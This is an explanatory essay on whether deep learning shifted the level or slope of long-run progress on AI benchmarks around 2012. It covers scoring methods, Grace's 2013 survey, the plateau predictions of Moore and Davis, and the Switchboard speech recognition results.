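# Did deep learning change the long-run trends on AI benchmarks around 2012?

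## How progress is recorded, and three ways a new method can change a trend

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, which learn features from data so that engineers don't have to design them by hand. Between about 2011 and 2018, it displaced earlier methods in speech recognition, image recognition, machine translation, the board game Go and language understanding. Researchers had been comparing systems in these fields before deep learning arrived, in some of them for decades, and scores were already improving. The question is whether deep learning changed the trend in those scores or only continued it.

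People close to the work thought in 2012 that something unusual was happening, though they did not all describe the same thing. In *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*, a New York Times article, Markoff (2012) quoted Yann LeCun of New York University, who had worked on neural networks since the 1980s and called the jump in accuracy "very rare indeed". Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto told the newspaper that the approach "scales beautifully", meaning that the networks get better as they are made bigger and faster. A table of scores can show a jump like the one LeCun described without the continued improvement Hinton expected, or the reverse.

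### Benchmarks and records

A benchmark is a fixed task and test set with a score, which lets people compare systems built in different years. The record is the best score anyone has published on it up to a given date. Because the record changes only when someone beats it, a year of failed attempts looks the same as a year with no attempts.

Some tests change more than others over the years. The best-known image benchmark is a yearly contest built on ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe the rules in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Every team trained on the same images and submitted guesses for a separate set of test images, and after the first year no team saw the right answers. But the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, and only 639 categories appeared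 in all of the first five contests. Speech researchers have changed their tests less. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) reports results on telephone conversations that NIST, the American standards institute, had used for an evaluation in 2000.

Benchmarks also record little further progress once error rates are close to zero, however much the field advances. The ImageNet organisers retired the classification contest in 2017, when, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winner's error was 2.25%, compared with about 5% for a trained human.

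### How each field keeps score

Speech recognition uses the word error rate. A scorer lines up the machine's transcript with a human one and counts the words that the machine got wrong, dropped or inserted. A tutorial at IJCAI (2015), an AI conference, defines the rate as that count divided by the number of words in the human transcript. If the speaker said "the cat is on the mat" and the machine wrote "a cat on the mat now", the machine got one word wrong, dropped one and inserted one. That is three errors in six words, or 50%. Small scoring conventions can affect the rate. NIST's rules treat hesitation words as optional, so the builders of the 2016 system deleted them from its output before scoring.

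Image recognition uses top-5 error, the share of images for which the right label is not among a system's five best guesses. Systems get five guesses because each image has only one label, even if it shows several objects. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, but labelling every object in more than a million photographs would have cost too much. Russakovsky and colleagues also tried counting only the first guess, and penalizing near misses, such as the wrong breed of dog, less than other errors. All the measures ranked the entrants in the same order. They are less reliable for judging trends, because measures that agree on the order can still disagree about the size of the gaps.

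Translation is harder to score because a sentence has many good translations. *Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced BLEU, which scores a machine translation by its overlap with human reference translations. BLEU measures the share of the machine's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in a reference. *Bleu* treats matching single words as a sign that the translation has the right content, and longer matches as a sign of fluency. In the formula given in *TensorBLEU* (2025), the score is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference. BLEU also caps the credit for repeated words, which *Enhanced Bilingual Evaluation Understudy* (2015) illustrates with two references, "the cat is on the mat" and "there is a cat on the mat". Without the cap, a machine that outputs "the" seven times would score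 seven out of seven on single words. With it, the machine gets two out of seven, because no reference contains "the" more than twice.

BLEU scores run from 0 to 1, though researchers usually report them from 0 to 100, and higher is better. Scores from different papers can be hard to compare. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018) showed that the score for one system's output from a 2017 contest changed depending on how one splits the reference text into words and treats capital letters, which many papers did not state. Its author, Post, responded with SacreBLEU, a program that standardizes these choices. Trends that include older papers still have to use scores from before SacreBLEU.

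Go has no answer key, so researchers measure a program's strength by its results against opponents. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and only the differences between them matter. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, a lead of 200 means 76%, and a lead of 400 means expected odds of about 10 to 1. Ratings are comparable only within a group of players who play one another. If a program has played only other programs, its rating can be very precise but still a poor guide to how it would do against people.

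Go players also have an older system of ranks. Beginners start at around 30 kyu and count down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. Among amateurs, one rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, which is a free move for the weaker player at the start. Among professionals, a rank is worth only a quarter to a third of a stone. The odds implied by a one-rank difference also vary between rating systems. A 1-kyu player should beat a 2-kyu player about 71% of the time on the European Go Federation's ratings and about 83% on the American Go Association's. If a program gained exactly one rank every year, its progress would be a straight line on a chart of ranks but quite possibly not on a chart of Elo.

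### What changed technically

Before deep learning, engineers usually built a recogniser from separate parts. The winner of the first ImageNet contest, in 2010, computed hand-designed descriptions of edges and textures, recoded them, and passed the result to a statistical classifier. Speech recognisers, according to *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), mostly combined one statistical model of sounds with another of how sounds follow one another. A neural network replaces much of this with layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted average of its inputs. Training runs examples through the network, measures the error at the output, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, many millions of times. This procedure, backpropagation, became popular in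 1986. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 had a similar design to one LeCun described in 1998, but with 60 million adjustable weights instead of 60,000. The difference was in the supply of labelled images and of graphics processors, chips made for video games that do many small calculations at once. The 2012 network took in raw pixel colours and learned every step from there to the label, which is called training "end to end".

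### One invented series, three outcomes

Suppose the record error on a benchmark is 40% in year 0 and falls each year by 5% of whatever error remains, to 38% in year 1 and 36.1% in year 2. In year 10, a new method sets a new record. The prior rate, meaning the average yearly improvement before this event, is 5%.

In a continuation, the record in year 10 is 23.9%, on the old trend line, and it keeps falling by 5% a year. In a level shift, the new method cuts errors by a further 30% in year 10 only, and then the 5% annual decline resumes from that lower level. In a slope change, errors fall by 10% a year from year 10 on, without a sudden drop. A level shift and a slope change can also happen together.

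| Year | Continuation | Level shift | Slope change | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 9 | 25.2% | 25.2% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| 10 | 23.9% | 16.8% | 23.9% | 16.8% |
| 11 | 22.8% | 15.9% | 21.6% | 15.1% |
| 15 | 18.5% | 13.0% | 14.1% | 9.9% |
| 20 | 14.3% | 10.0% | 8.4% | 5.8% |
| 30 | 8.6% | 6.0% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

A 30% cut in error is plausible. Markoff reported that Microsoft's head of research claimed a cut of that size for the company's new speech software, and the record error rate on ImageNet fell by more than that in 2012.

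A level shift is obvious at once, but a slope change is nearly invisible at first. In year 11 it adds 1.2 points, a difference that a slightly different test set could produce, and it does not add more than the level shift until year 17. Someone who looks at the record a year or two after a new method arrives will therefore miss a slope change.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when a law or a vaccine arrives in the middle of a run of data, and they have worked out the vocabulary. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, extend the old trend past the event, call the extension the counterfactual, and measure the change against it. Their example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places in January 2005, after which they estimate a one-off drop of 11% in hospital admissions for acute heart trouble.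 Applied to a benchmark, their model, with a later correction, reads:

log error = b₀ + b₁·T + b₂·X + b₃·(T − T₀)·X

Here T is the year, T₀ is the year of the new method, and X is 0 before T₀ and 1 from T₀ on. b₁ is the slope of the old trend, b₂ is the level shift, and b₃ is the slope change. Continuation means b₂ and b₃ are both zero.

The 2016 equation multiplied b₃ by T alone. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) changed this to T − T₀ in a *Corrigendum* because the earlier version could mislead. Fitting the old equation to the slope-change column of the invented series gives a b₂ equivalent to a 72% rise in errors in the year of the new method, although the column has no jump that year. The spurious rise is the gap between the two lines at year 0, when the later line is extended back that far.

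Their list of possible shapes includes a temporary level change. A record cannot go back up, so such a change appears in it as a plateau. Suppose the 30% drop happens in year 10 but the new method then gets no better. The record stays at 16.8% until year 17, when the old trend would have reached that level anyway. If progress then resumes at 5% a year, the jump has brought seven years of ordinary improvement forward but has no long-run effect. In year 12, nobody could distinguish this from a lasting level change.

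### Raw error and log error

In the continuation column, progress never slows, because the error is constructed to shrink by the same proportion every decade. But the error falls by 16 points in the first ten years, just under 10 in the next ten and less than 6 in the ten after that. The curve therefore flattens on an ordinary chart, and a reader would say that progress was slowing down.

Log error is the logarithm of the error rate. In base 2, each halving of the error rate lowers it by exactly 1. The continuation series then goes from 5.32 in year 0 to 4.58, 3.84 and 3.10 in years 10, 20 and 30, a straight line that falls by 0.74 each decade. The level shift becomes two parallel lines with a step of 0.51 between them, and the slope change becomes a single line with a kink. *Trends in maternal mortality in China and Hainan Province* similarly fits changes of level and slope to the logarithm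 of a death rate, at three dates fixed in advance.

Raw error can also hide a real change. In the last year before the new method, the invented record improves by 1.3 points. In year 20 of the slope-change column, it improves by 0.9 points, so progress seems slower, although the proportional rate of improvement has doubled.

The same progress can also look steady in raw error but accelerating in log error. If the record error rate falls by 2 percentage points every year, it follows a straight line on the raw scale. On the log scale the line bends downwards, because going from 40% to 38% removes a twentieth of the errors, while going from 10% to 8% removes a fifth.

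The log scale is the better default for error rates because error can keep halving, whereas a straight line in raw error must stop at zero (after 20 years in this example). The log scale is less reliable near the bottom, because some errors come from the test itself, such as ambiguous recordings and wrong labels. These errors create a floor that is hard to locate. *Achieving Human Parity* put human error on the two halves of its telephone test at 5.8% and 11.0%, while a separate transcription experiment on the same recordings, cited in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors*, got 5.1% and 6.8%. As a record nears such a floor, its log error flattens, even if researchers are removing the avoidable errors as fast as ever. Elo needs no conversion, since equal steps in rating multiply the odds by equal factors. BLEU is awkward on either scale because it does not count errors.

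### Why the answer matters

In year 9 of the invented series, a forecaster can extend the line so far and predict that the error will reach 10% in about year 27. If the next big change of method leaves the trend intact, this forecast is right, even though the forecaster didn't know what the method would be. After a level shift, the error reaches 10% around year 20, so the predicted date is about seven years too late, as it is for every later milestone. After a slope change, the error reaches 10% in about year 18, and the gap between the predicted and actual dates grows with each later milestone.

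Extrapolation is safer if large changes of method have usually left trends unchanged. The deep learning years are a good test of this because one method entered several fields that were already recording progress. Even if the trends continued, deep learning could still have been important, because the older methods might have stalled without it. We can compare results with the earlier trend, but nobody knows how much the older methods would have improved by themselves.

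The same uncertainty applies to trends that deep learning has produced. Scaling laws describe how larger networks trained on more data get predictably better. In 2024, Understanding AI wrote that there was at least a chance these laws would "run out of steam" within a few years, and that the field would then need people willing to try something different.

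## What surveys of 2012 and 2013 said about progress

In 2012 and 2013, just before deep learning spread through their fields, several researchers wrote down their guesses about whether decades of progress would continue, slow down or stop. They couldn't adjust their views to fit what came next, so their papers show how the old trends looked at the time.

### Grace's survey of six areas

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Katja Grace (2013) compiled data on how fast algorithms improve. She was a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. When it released the report in August, MIRI (2013) defined algorithmic progress as "better performance per fixed amount of computing hardware". Grace wanted to know what might happen once AI systems improve their own software. She reasoned that if algorithms reliably double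 in quality every six months to five years, a feedback loop of self-improvement might run on a similar timescale. The size of jumps in quality also mattered, because a group that made a large jump could get far ahead of its competitors.

She described the report as "a collection of first glances". It draws on competition results, rating lists, conference slides and correspondence with experts.

| Area | Pace of improvement | Contribution of hardware |
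|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a logical formula can be true) | 5–15% a year in recent competitions | None, because the competitions used fixed hardware |
| Games: chess | About 50 Elo points a year over four decades | About half, on very noisy estimates |
| Games: Go | About one stone a year over three decades | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | Record grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades | Unclear |
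| Physics simulations | Varied | About half |
| Operations research: mixed integer programming (planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers) | Some solvers doubled in speed every year | None, because the tests used modern hardware throughout |
| Machine learning | "Steeply diminishing progress" in percentage accuracy, with some vision tasks recently faster | Not separated |

From these figures, Grace estimated that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware, or between a third and half of the total improvement. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* quotes scientific advisers to the US President, who wrote in 2010 that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" gains from faster processors. Their claim fits the results for integer-programming solvers, but not those for chess or Go.

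Grace also concluded that improvements tend to be incremental and to form a fairly smooth curve on the scale of years. Chess, Go and factoring support this best, since they advanced by similar amounts every few years. Satisfiability solvers improved much more erratically. After two years, they took almost as long as before on some problems and a tiny fraction of the time on others. Some versions of the integer-programming solvers brought more than five times as much progress as others.

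### Selection and scale

Grace warned that people tend to notice and report the algorithms that improve fastest. In her satisfiability data, for example, surveys with test problems chosen after the fact showed much faster progress than the competitions did. She therefore put more trust in tests planned before the results were known. Benchmarks can also mislead because researchers work towards whatever the benchmark measures. A speech recogniser is easier to score in one set of conditions than in all the conditions where people want to use it, and its performance in that one set may improve faster than its performance overall. Both biases should make progress look too fast, which makes the gloomy finding about machine learning more striking.

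She also warned that when progress slows on one measure, it always accelerates on some other. Each doubling of a chess program's speed doubles the number of positions it examines, but adds only a roughly constant amount to its Elo rating. In machine translation, percentage accuracy seemed to be improving more slowly than before, but a percentage point gained at around 90% accuracy arguably adds more to the software's usefulness than one gained at around 30%.

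Grace's summary reports "steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy". Yearly gains in percentage accuracy shrink even when the error rate falls by the same proportion every year, so the summary leaves open whether machine learning was slowing down in proportional terms.

Progress probably did slow on at least one task, parsing, which means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Grace lists reported accuracies of 60–77% in 1989, 90% in 1992 and 93.2% in 2008. The error rate fell from at least 23% to 10% in the first three years, or by at least 24% a year, and then to 6.8% over the next 16 years, or by about 2.4% a year. If the figures are reliable, progress slowed both in percentage points and in proportion to the remaining error. However, the most recent figures are not directly comparable, according to the textbook from which Grace took them.

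Rising effort could also hide a slowdown. Grace assumed that the number of people working on a problem stays roughly stable over a few years, but she noted that the US Department of Defense raised its annual spending on biometrics from $377 million in 2007 to $770 million in 2011. Face recognition improved over the same decade, but we cannot tell from her data how much of the improvement came from that spending.

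### Moore's floor under speech recognition errors

Roger Moore, a speech researcher at the University of Sheffield, made a stronger claim than diminishing returns. Grace reports that in a talk in Oxford in January 2012, he described error rates in conversational speech as approaching an asymptote of 20 to 50%, meaning they would get ever closer to that level but never fall below it. Plotting the errors on a log scale would not remove the plateau, since a record stuck at 20% is flat on that scale too. Human transcribers get between 5 and 11% of words wrong on such recordings, so machines would have stayed far behind them.

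Moore had been developing the argument for about ten years, beginning with training data. *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems and Human Listeners* (Moore, 2003) used published results for systems that transcribed broadcast news after training on between ten minutes and 140 hours of speech. Word error rates fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the training hours. In one series, the error rate went from 26.4% with 8 hours of data to 21.0% with 140 hours, or about 1.3 percentage points for each doubling of the data. At that pace, the error rate would reach zero after another 16 doublings, at nearly 10 million hours. Moore's own estimates for the different series ranged from 600,000 to 10 million hours.

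He compared these figures with how much speech people hear. By his rough estimate, a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours and an 80-year-old about 150,000. A machine trained on as much speech as the ten-year-old would still get 10 to 20% of words wrong. The straight line is also optimistic, because a fixed drop of 1.3 points removes a growing share of the remaining errors.

In 2003, Moore thought that more data alone would not "alter the slope" of these lines, and he concluded that researchers needed a change of approach that could. He meant the slope against the amount of data, not against time. But if the supply of training data doubles at regular intervals, a method that gains more from each doubling also makes the record fall faster each year.

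Two years later, he tried extrapolating over time. Moore (2005), in *Research Challenges in the Automation of Spoken Language Interaction*, started from the popular observation that word error rates were falling by 10% a year. He had calculated that speech recognition needed a fivefold cut in errors to compete with other ways of entering data, which takes about 15 years at that rate. Applied to published results, the trend gave dates at which different tasks should be good enough:

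- letters of the alphabet by 1995
- newspaper text read aloud by 2009
- conversational speech by 2012
- strings of digits by 2030

Moore concluded from the first date that something was wrong. If machines had been able to recognise spelled-out letters for ten years, he argued, there would have been a surge of products that used spelling, and there had been none. He decided that steady progress on individual tasks was misleading and that the overall trend was much slower. His surveys of speech researchers also suggested slow progress. In 1997 the average respondent expected voice recognition to be common in homes by 2010. In 2003 the average answer was 2016, so the expected wait was still 13 years.

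By 2005 Moore thought that the performance of speech systems "may be asymptoting" at a level too poor for many uses. Moore (2007), in *PRESENCE*, suggested that the cause might be "a fundamental flaw in the underlying architecture", and proposed a new architecture based on how living things use feedback to control their actions. In the abstract of a 2010 talk, *Spoken Language Processing*, he put the asymptote "well short of human performance". His guess that a new architecture would be necessary was reasonable, but the neural networks that soon took over were not the architecture he had proposed.

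### Davis on plateaus in language and vision

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, saw the same pattern in more fields. In *The Singularity and the State of the Art in Artificial Intelligence*, Davis (2012) argued that superhuman general intelligence was not imminent because machines were so far below human ability in vision and language. In a passage that Grace quotes, he observed that the best software for most such tasks levels off considerably below human ability, after which further improvement is "extremely difficult and extremely slow", although there are "important exceptions". According to his web page, Davis wrote the paper in May 2012, five months before the ImageNet result, but the journal did not publish it until 2014.

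He explained the pattern in an email to Chris Hallquist, who helped Grace collect information. Work on a language task typically begins with an almost trivial method that does quite well. For example, a program can guess that a pronoun refers to the most recent candidate and be right 75 to 80% of the time. In the second stage, researchers make a notable improvement with moderate effort, for instance by using statistics on which words tend to follow one another. In the third, they raise the score somewhat further with huge amounts of data and the best machine learning available. In the fourth, they can only do more of the same, with steadily diminishing returns.

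Davis took his examples from translation and information extraction. A few years earlier, a translation researcher who interviewed in his department had scored about 0.37 on BLEU, while competitors had 0.35. Davis was unimpressed until Ralph Grishman, the department's expert, told him that two points of BLEU were really hard to get. For information extraction, or pulling facts out of text, Davis cited FRUMP, a program that one doctoral student wrote in 1979. It got about 40% of the facts right in newspaper stories on subjects such as earthquakes, and systems 35 years later scored in the mid-60s. Davis said that the two figures were not comparable and that he did not systematically keep track of numbers. If they were comparable, the error rate would have fallen by about 1.5% a year, which is very slow.

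The four stages plausibly explain why returns diminish within one set of methods, but not why a new set couldn't start again from the second stage. Davis seems to have recognized this, because he limited the fourth stage to "the current state of things" and began his email by conceding that startling improvements sometimes happen. His example was Geoffrey Hinton's recent success, which he understood to have blown the competition "out of the water". (He placed it at PASCAL VOC, a smaller image contest, but almost certainly meant ImageNet.) Davis and an optimist could therefore have agreed about the plateaus but disagreed about how often a new method ends a plateau.

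### Signs of change in vision

Grace's survey also contains mixed evidence that image recognition was starting to improve. Progress at locating objects had been slow in 2011 in the PASCAL VOC contests, where the organisers sometimes ran new programs on old images to allow comparison. Grace also gave two claims of large jumps, under the heading of anecdotal evidence.

In 2012, a Google team reported 15.8% accuracy at sorting ImageNet pictures into 20,000 categories, which it called a 70% relative improvement on the previous best. In a 2013 email to Hallquist, Yann LeCun dismissed that result as "totally passé" and called the "smashing victory" of Hinton's team in the ImageNet contest the defining moment. He wrote that computer vision researchers were stunned that the team could get 15% error when everyone else got 25%.

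These two results illustrate Grace's warning about scale. Google's 70% relative improvement implies a previous accuracy of about 9.3%, so its team cut the error rate by only 7%, from 90.7% to 84.2%. Hinton's team cut errors by 40%, but its relative gain in accuracy, from 75% to 85%, was only 13%. Google's improvement is therefore larger when measured by accuracy, and Hinton's when measured by errors. The tasks differed greatly in difficulty, so neither comparison is quite fair, but anyone who relied on the headline percentages could have misjudged which result was more important.

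According to LeCun, Hinton's team had used "my good old convolutional net", a type of network that applies the same small filters all over an image. He said the new part was very efficient code for graphics processors. It let the team train a model in about a week on a single machine, and the team spent eight months trying tricks to improve the results. LeCun had an interest in crediting a method he had championed for decades. If he was right, though, the obstacle had been a shortage of computing power and data, and both were becoming more plentiful. His account also makes it harder to separate the effects of hardware and algorithms, as Grace had tried to do, because faster hardware had turned an old algorithm into the best one.

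### What a reader in 2013 could have concluded

Grace's survey gave good reason to expect steady progress in chess and Go for at least a few more years, but much weaker reason to expect plateaus in speech, vision and language. The evidence for plateaus was mostly expert impressions and reprinted charts, and both Moore and Davis were extrapolating from the methods then in use. The best method found so far sets the record on a benchmark, so one method's limits hold the record back only until another method does better. Moore had made much the same point in 2003.

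Readers also had public evidence from speech recognition. Nine months before the survey, Markoff's New York Times article reported Microsoft's claim that its new speech software cut errors by about 30%. A careful reader could fairly have concluded that error rates on conversational speech might soon fall below their supposed floor. It would have been much harder to predict whether progress would then be faster than before or merely resume from a lower error rate.

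Speech recognition errors did fall below the predicted floor. In *Beyond Siri*, a lecture given in Puerto Rico in January 2015, three years after the Oxford talk, Moore (2015) called automatic speech recognition "effectively a solved problem" and said the open challenge was to work out why people say what they say. The extrapolation he had rejected in 2005, which dated conversational speech recognition to 2012, was much closer to the outcome than the asymptote was. Object recognition also improved past the plateau Davis had described, though his language examples took longer to test. AI Impacts, a research group that hosts a summary of Grace's findings, has added a note that the findings stop in 2013 and that, as of 2017, machine learning had generally been seen to progress more since then.

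Some of the problems Moore described remained after recognisers had passed his asymptote. In 2005 he wrote that they coped badly with accents and with noisy or spontaneous speech. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* was written after machines had reached human error rates on a standard set of 40 telephone calls. The essay describes the recent gains as "astounding" but the claims of human-level performance as "too broad", partly because accents and noise still caused trouble.

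Moore's 2003 estimate of how much data machines would need has also held up fairly well. The University of Zurich reports that a version of Whisper, a deep learning system, outperformed human listeners in the university's tests after training on more than 500 years of continuous speech. That is about 4.4 million hours, well within Moore's range, although he was estimating what older methods would need to get close to zero errors on broadcast news.

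## The case that deep learning reset the level: speech and image recognition

Speech and image recognition are the best evidence that deep learning moved records to a new level. In both fields, researchers ran the old and new methods on the same test at about the same time, so measuring the gap between them doesn't require extrapolating the earlier trend. On ImageNet, the record error rate fell by about as much as people usually claim. In speech recognition, the usually quoted gap between the two methods is real, but the record improved by much less at first.

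### Telephone speech before neural networks

Most of the evidence on speech comes from Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between pairs of strangers discussing an assigned topic. Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016) quotes a 1995 conference paper that put error rates on Switchboard at around 50%, down from around 70% shortly before. The improvement came from more complex models of sounds, a language model based on three-word sequences, and more training recordings. Going from 70% to 50% removes 29% of the errors, which is nearly as large a reduction as those that later made deep learning famous. However, both figures are rough levels, not scores on one fixed test.

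Researchers still use the fixed test from NIST's 2000 evaluation. Half of it comes from Switchboard and half from CallHome, a collection of calls between friends and relatives. The best-known record was set on the Switchboard half, which has only 40 speakers, about two hours of audio and about 21,000 words.

By the mid-2000s, strong systems got roughly 15% of words wrong, and the record then improved little until neural networks arrived. The IBM paper *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) gives 14% as the level from which deep learning's gains began. Microsoft's best system of the older kind had an error rate of 17.1%.

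This plateau may partly reflect a lack of attempts. Saon and colleagues remark that nobody had used the official test sets of 2002 to 2004 for more than a decade. Microsoft did test on the 2003 set in 2011, but the remark still suggests that fewer groups were competing on telephone speech. If so, the older methods might have been able to improve on 15%.

### A network inside the old recogniser

A speech recogniser of the 2000s cut the recording into short overlapping slices, with a new one starting every hundredth of a second, and described each slice with a few dozen numbers. It then searched for the sequence of words that best explained the slices. It treated each speech sound as a chain of three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end, and used different versions of the chain for different neighbouring sounds. In this approach, called a hidden Markov model, the speaker either stays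 in the same state or moves to the next at each slice, and the recogniser infers the states from the audio. Microsoft's system had 9,304 states. A separate language model scored how plausible each sequence of words was.

The recogniser used a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell curves, to judge how well a slice of audio matched a given state. Microsoft used 40 bell curves per state, each in 39 dimensions, and fitted them so that the sum was high for slices like those the state had produced in the training data.

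*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint overview by researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, describes two weaknesses of these mixtures. First, they are inefficient when the data lie close to a curved surface. Covering the surface of a sphere, for example, takes very many bell curves, although a suitable equation describes it with a few numbers. Speech probably has a similarly simple structure, because it is produced by a few changing settings in the vocal tract. Second, adding neighbouring slices to the input helped little, because the type of bell curve that was practical to compute works well only if its inputs are uncorrelated.

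Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the mixtures with a deep network and kept the rest of the recogniser. Their network looked at a slice together with the five slices on either side of it, and produced a probability for each of the 9,304 states. The hidden Markov model needed the reverse, the probability of the audio given the state, which follows from Bayes' rule:

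p(audio | state) = P(state | audio) · p(audio) / P(state)

P(state) is how often the state occurs in the training data. The term p(audio) is the same for every state, so the recogniser can leave it out when comparing states. The old recogniser also supplied the network's training labels, by lining up each recording with its transcript and marking which state each slice belonged to.

Because only one component changed, the researchers could see where the gain came from. A follow-up paper by Seide, Li and colleagues, in *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*, lists the steps on the Switchboard half of the 2000 test:

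| Model of the sounds | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 23.6% |
| Network with one hidden layer, one slice at a time | 26.0% |
| The same with five neighbouring slices on each side | 22.4% |
| Seven hidden layers, same number of weights | 17.1% |
| The same with better training labels | 16.4% |
| The same after removing about two thirds of the weights | 16.1% |

About 70% of the total gain came from rearranging the same number of weights into seven layers. Making the single layer much wider hardly helped, leaving the error rate at 22.1%. Researchers had tried networks with one hidden layer on speech two decades earlier, but the networks didn't outperform Gaussian mixtures by enough to replace them. The table is consistent with that result and is good evidence that depth, rather than neural networks in general, made the difference.

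### What the one-third cut compares

The result that made the work famous comes from a different set of calls, half of NIST's 2003 test. On these calls, the network lowered the error rate from 27.4% to 18.5%, a cut of about a third. Both systems trained on the same 309 hours of speech. Both went through each recording once ("single-pass") and didn't adjust to the speaker's voice ("speaker-independent").

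Nobody trying to set a record would have used the 27.4% system. The best recognisers of the time adapted to each speaker, processed each recording several times, and combined the outputs of several systems by a vote. They also trained on far more speech. Microsoft had such a system, and the results from Seide and colleagues allow a direct comparison:

| System | Training speech | 2000 test (Switchboard half) | 2003 test (half) |
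|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures, single-pass, speaker-independent | 309 hours | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Deep network, single-pass, speaker-independent | 309 hours | 16.1% | 18.5% |
| Deep network with speaker adaptation | 309 hours | 15.5% | 16.9% |
| Gaussian mixtures with speaker adaptation and several passes | 2,000 hours | 17.1% | 18.6% |

Compared with Microsoft's own best system, the famous network cut errors by about 6% on the first test and by less than 1% on the second. With speaker adaptation, the reduction grew to about 9% on both. If other groups had reached a 14% error rate by 2011, the network did not hold the record.

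Speaker adaptation explains some of the difference between 9% and a third. It helped the older method much more than the network, because the network had already learned to ignore many of the differences between voices. When Seide and colleagues adapted both systems, still with 309 hours of training speech, the older one got 20.4% of words wrong and the network got 16.4% wrong. This reduction of a fifth is probably the fairest single figure for the effect of the network alone.

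The rest of the difference comes from data. The network matched or beat a system trained on more than six times as much speech. Moore had called for this kind of approach in 2003, but its effect on the record was limited until somebody trained a network on the larger collection. That training was slow because engineers couldn't easily spread it over a large cluster of machines, as they could with Gaussian mixtures. Hinton and colleagues considered this the networks' biggest disadvantage.

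Later results suggest how much difference the larger collection made. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* includes early results for several networks that Microsoft trained on it. One was a plain network that, like the one from 2011, passes information straight from one layer to the next. Its error rate on the Switchboard half of the 2000 test was 13.4%, or 11.5% when it also received a summary of each speaker's voice. The 11.5% rate is a third below the 17.1% of the best older system, so the headline cut did eventually show up between full-strength systems. But it also reflects five years of smaller refinements, some of which might have helped the older method too. The level shift from replacing the Gaussian mixtures was therefore probably larger than the 9% visible in 2011 but smaller than a third, and it took several years to reach the record.

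### Results on other speech tasks

The overview by Hinton and colleagues also reports tests outside Switchboard. Its results for five large tasks, two of them at Google, all favour the network, but by very different margins:

| Task | Training speech for the network | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, 2003 test | 309 hours | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
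| Switchboard, 2000 test | 309 hours | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 hours | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences wrong) | 24 hours | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 hours | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast news | 50 hours | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

The two smallest gains came where the older systems already adapted to the speaker, which fits what Microsoft found on Switchboard. The Google voice result is more impressive than it looks, because the older system had trained on much more data than the network. Seide, Li and Yu also tested their 2011 network on four kinds of recording that were less like its training data, such as voicemail and teleconferences, and it cut errors by 22 to 28%. The networks did better in every test, but the gain on Switchboard was larger than typical.

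TIMIT, a small and much-studied collection of read sentences, gives less support to a sudden shift. Systems on TIMIT identify individual speech sounds instead of words. A deep network beat the best published result there, but at about the same time another group achieved a similar improvement with the best techniques from larger, older-style recognisers. By the time of the overview, the best deep network got 20.5% of sounds wrong and the best older system 21.7%, so the network made only about 6% fewer errors. Hinton and colleagues cautioned that gains on TIMIT may not carry over to larger tasks.

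Researchers disagreed about how the change compared with earlier ones. In *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Seide (2013) claimed a cut of more than 40% on Switchboard for speaker-independent systems and called it "arguably the largest gain obtained through a single technology" in the field. The joint overview, co-written by his colleagues Deng and Yu, had ranked the algorithm that made hidden Markov models trainable nearly four decades earlier as the largest. Seide's comparison is again limited to speaker-independent systems, so it is weak evidence about the record. But the field considered the gain large enough to switch. By 2014, according to *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, deep networks were a central part of nearly all the best recognisers.

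### The Switchboard record after 2011

The record then fell a long way below the old plateau:

| Date | Group | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the gains from deep learning | | About 14% |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% |
| 2016 | IBM | 6.6% |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% |
| March 2017 | IBM | 5.5% |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% |
| By June 2022 | IBM | 4.3% |

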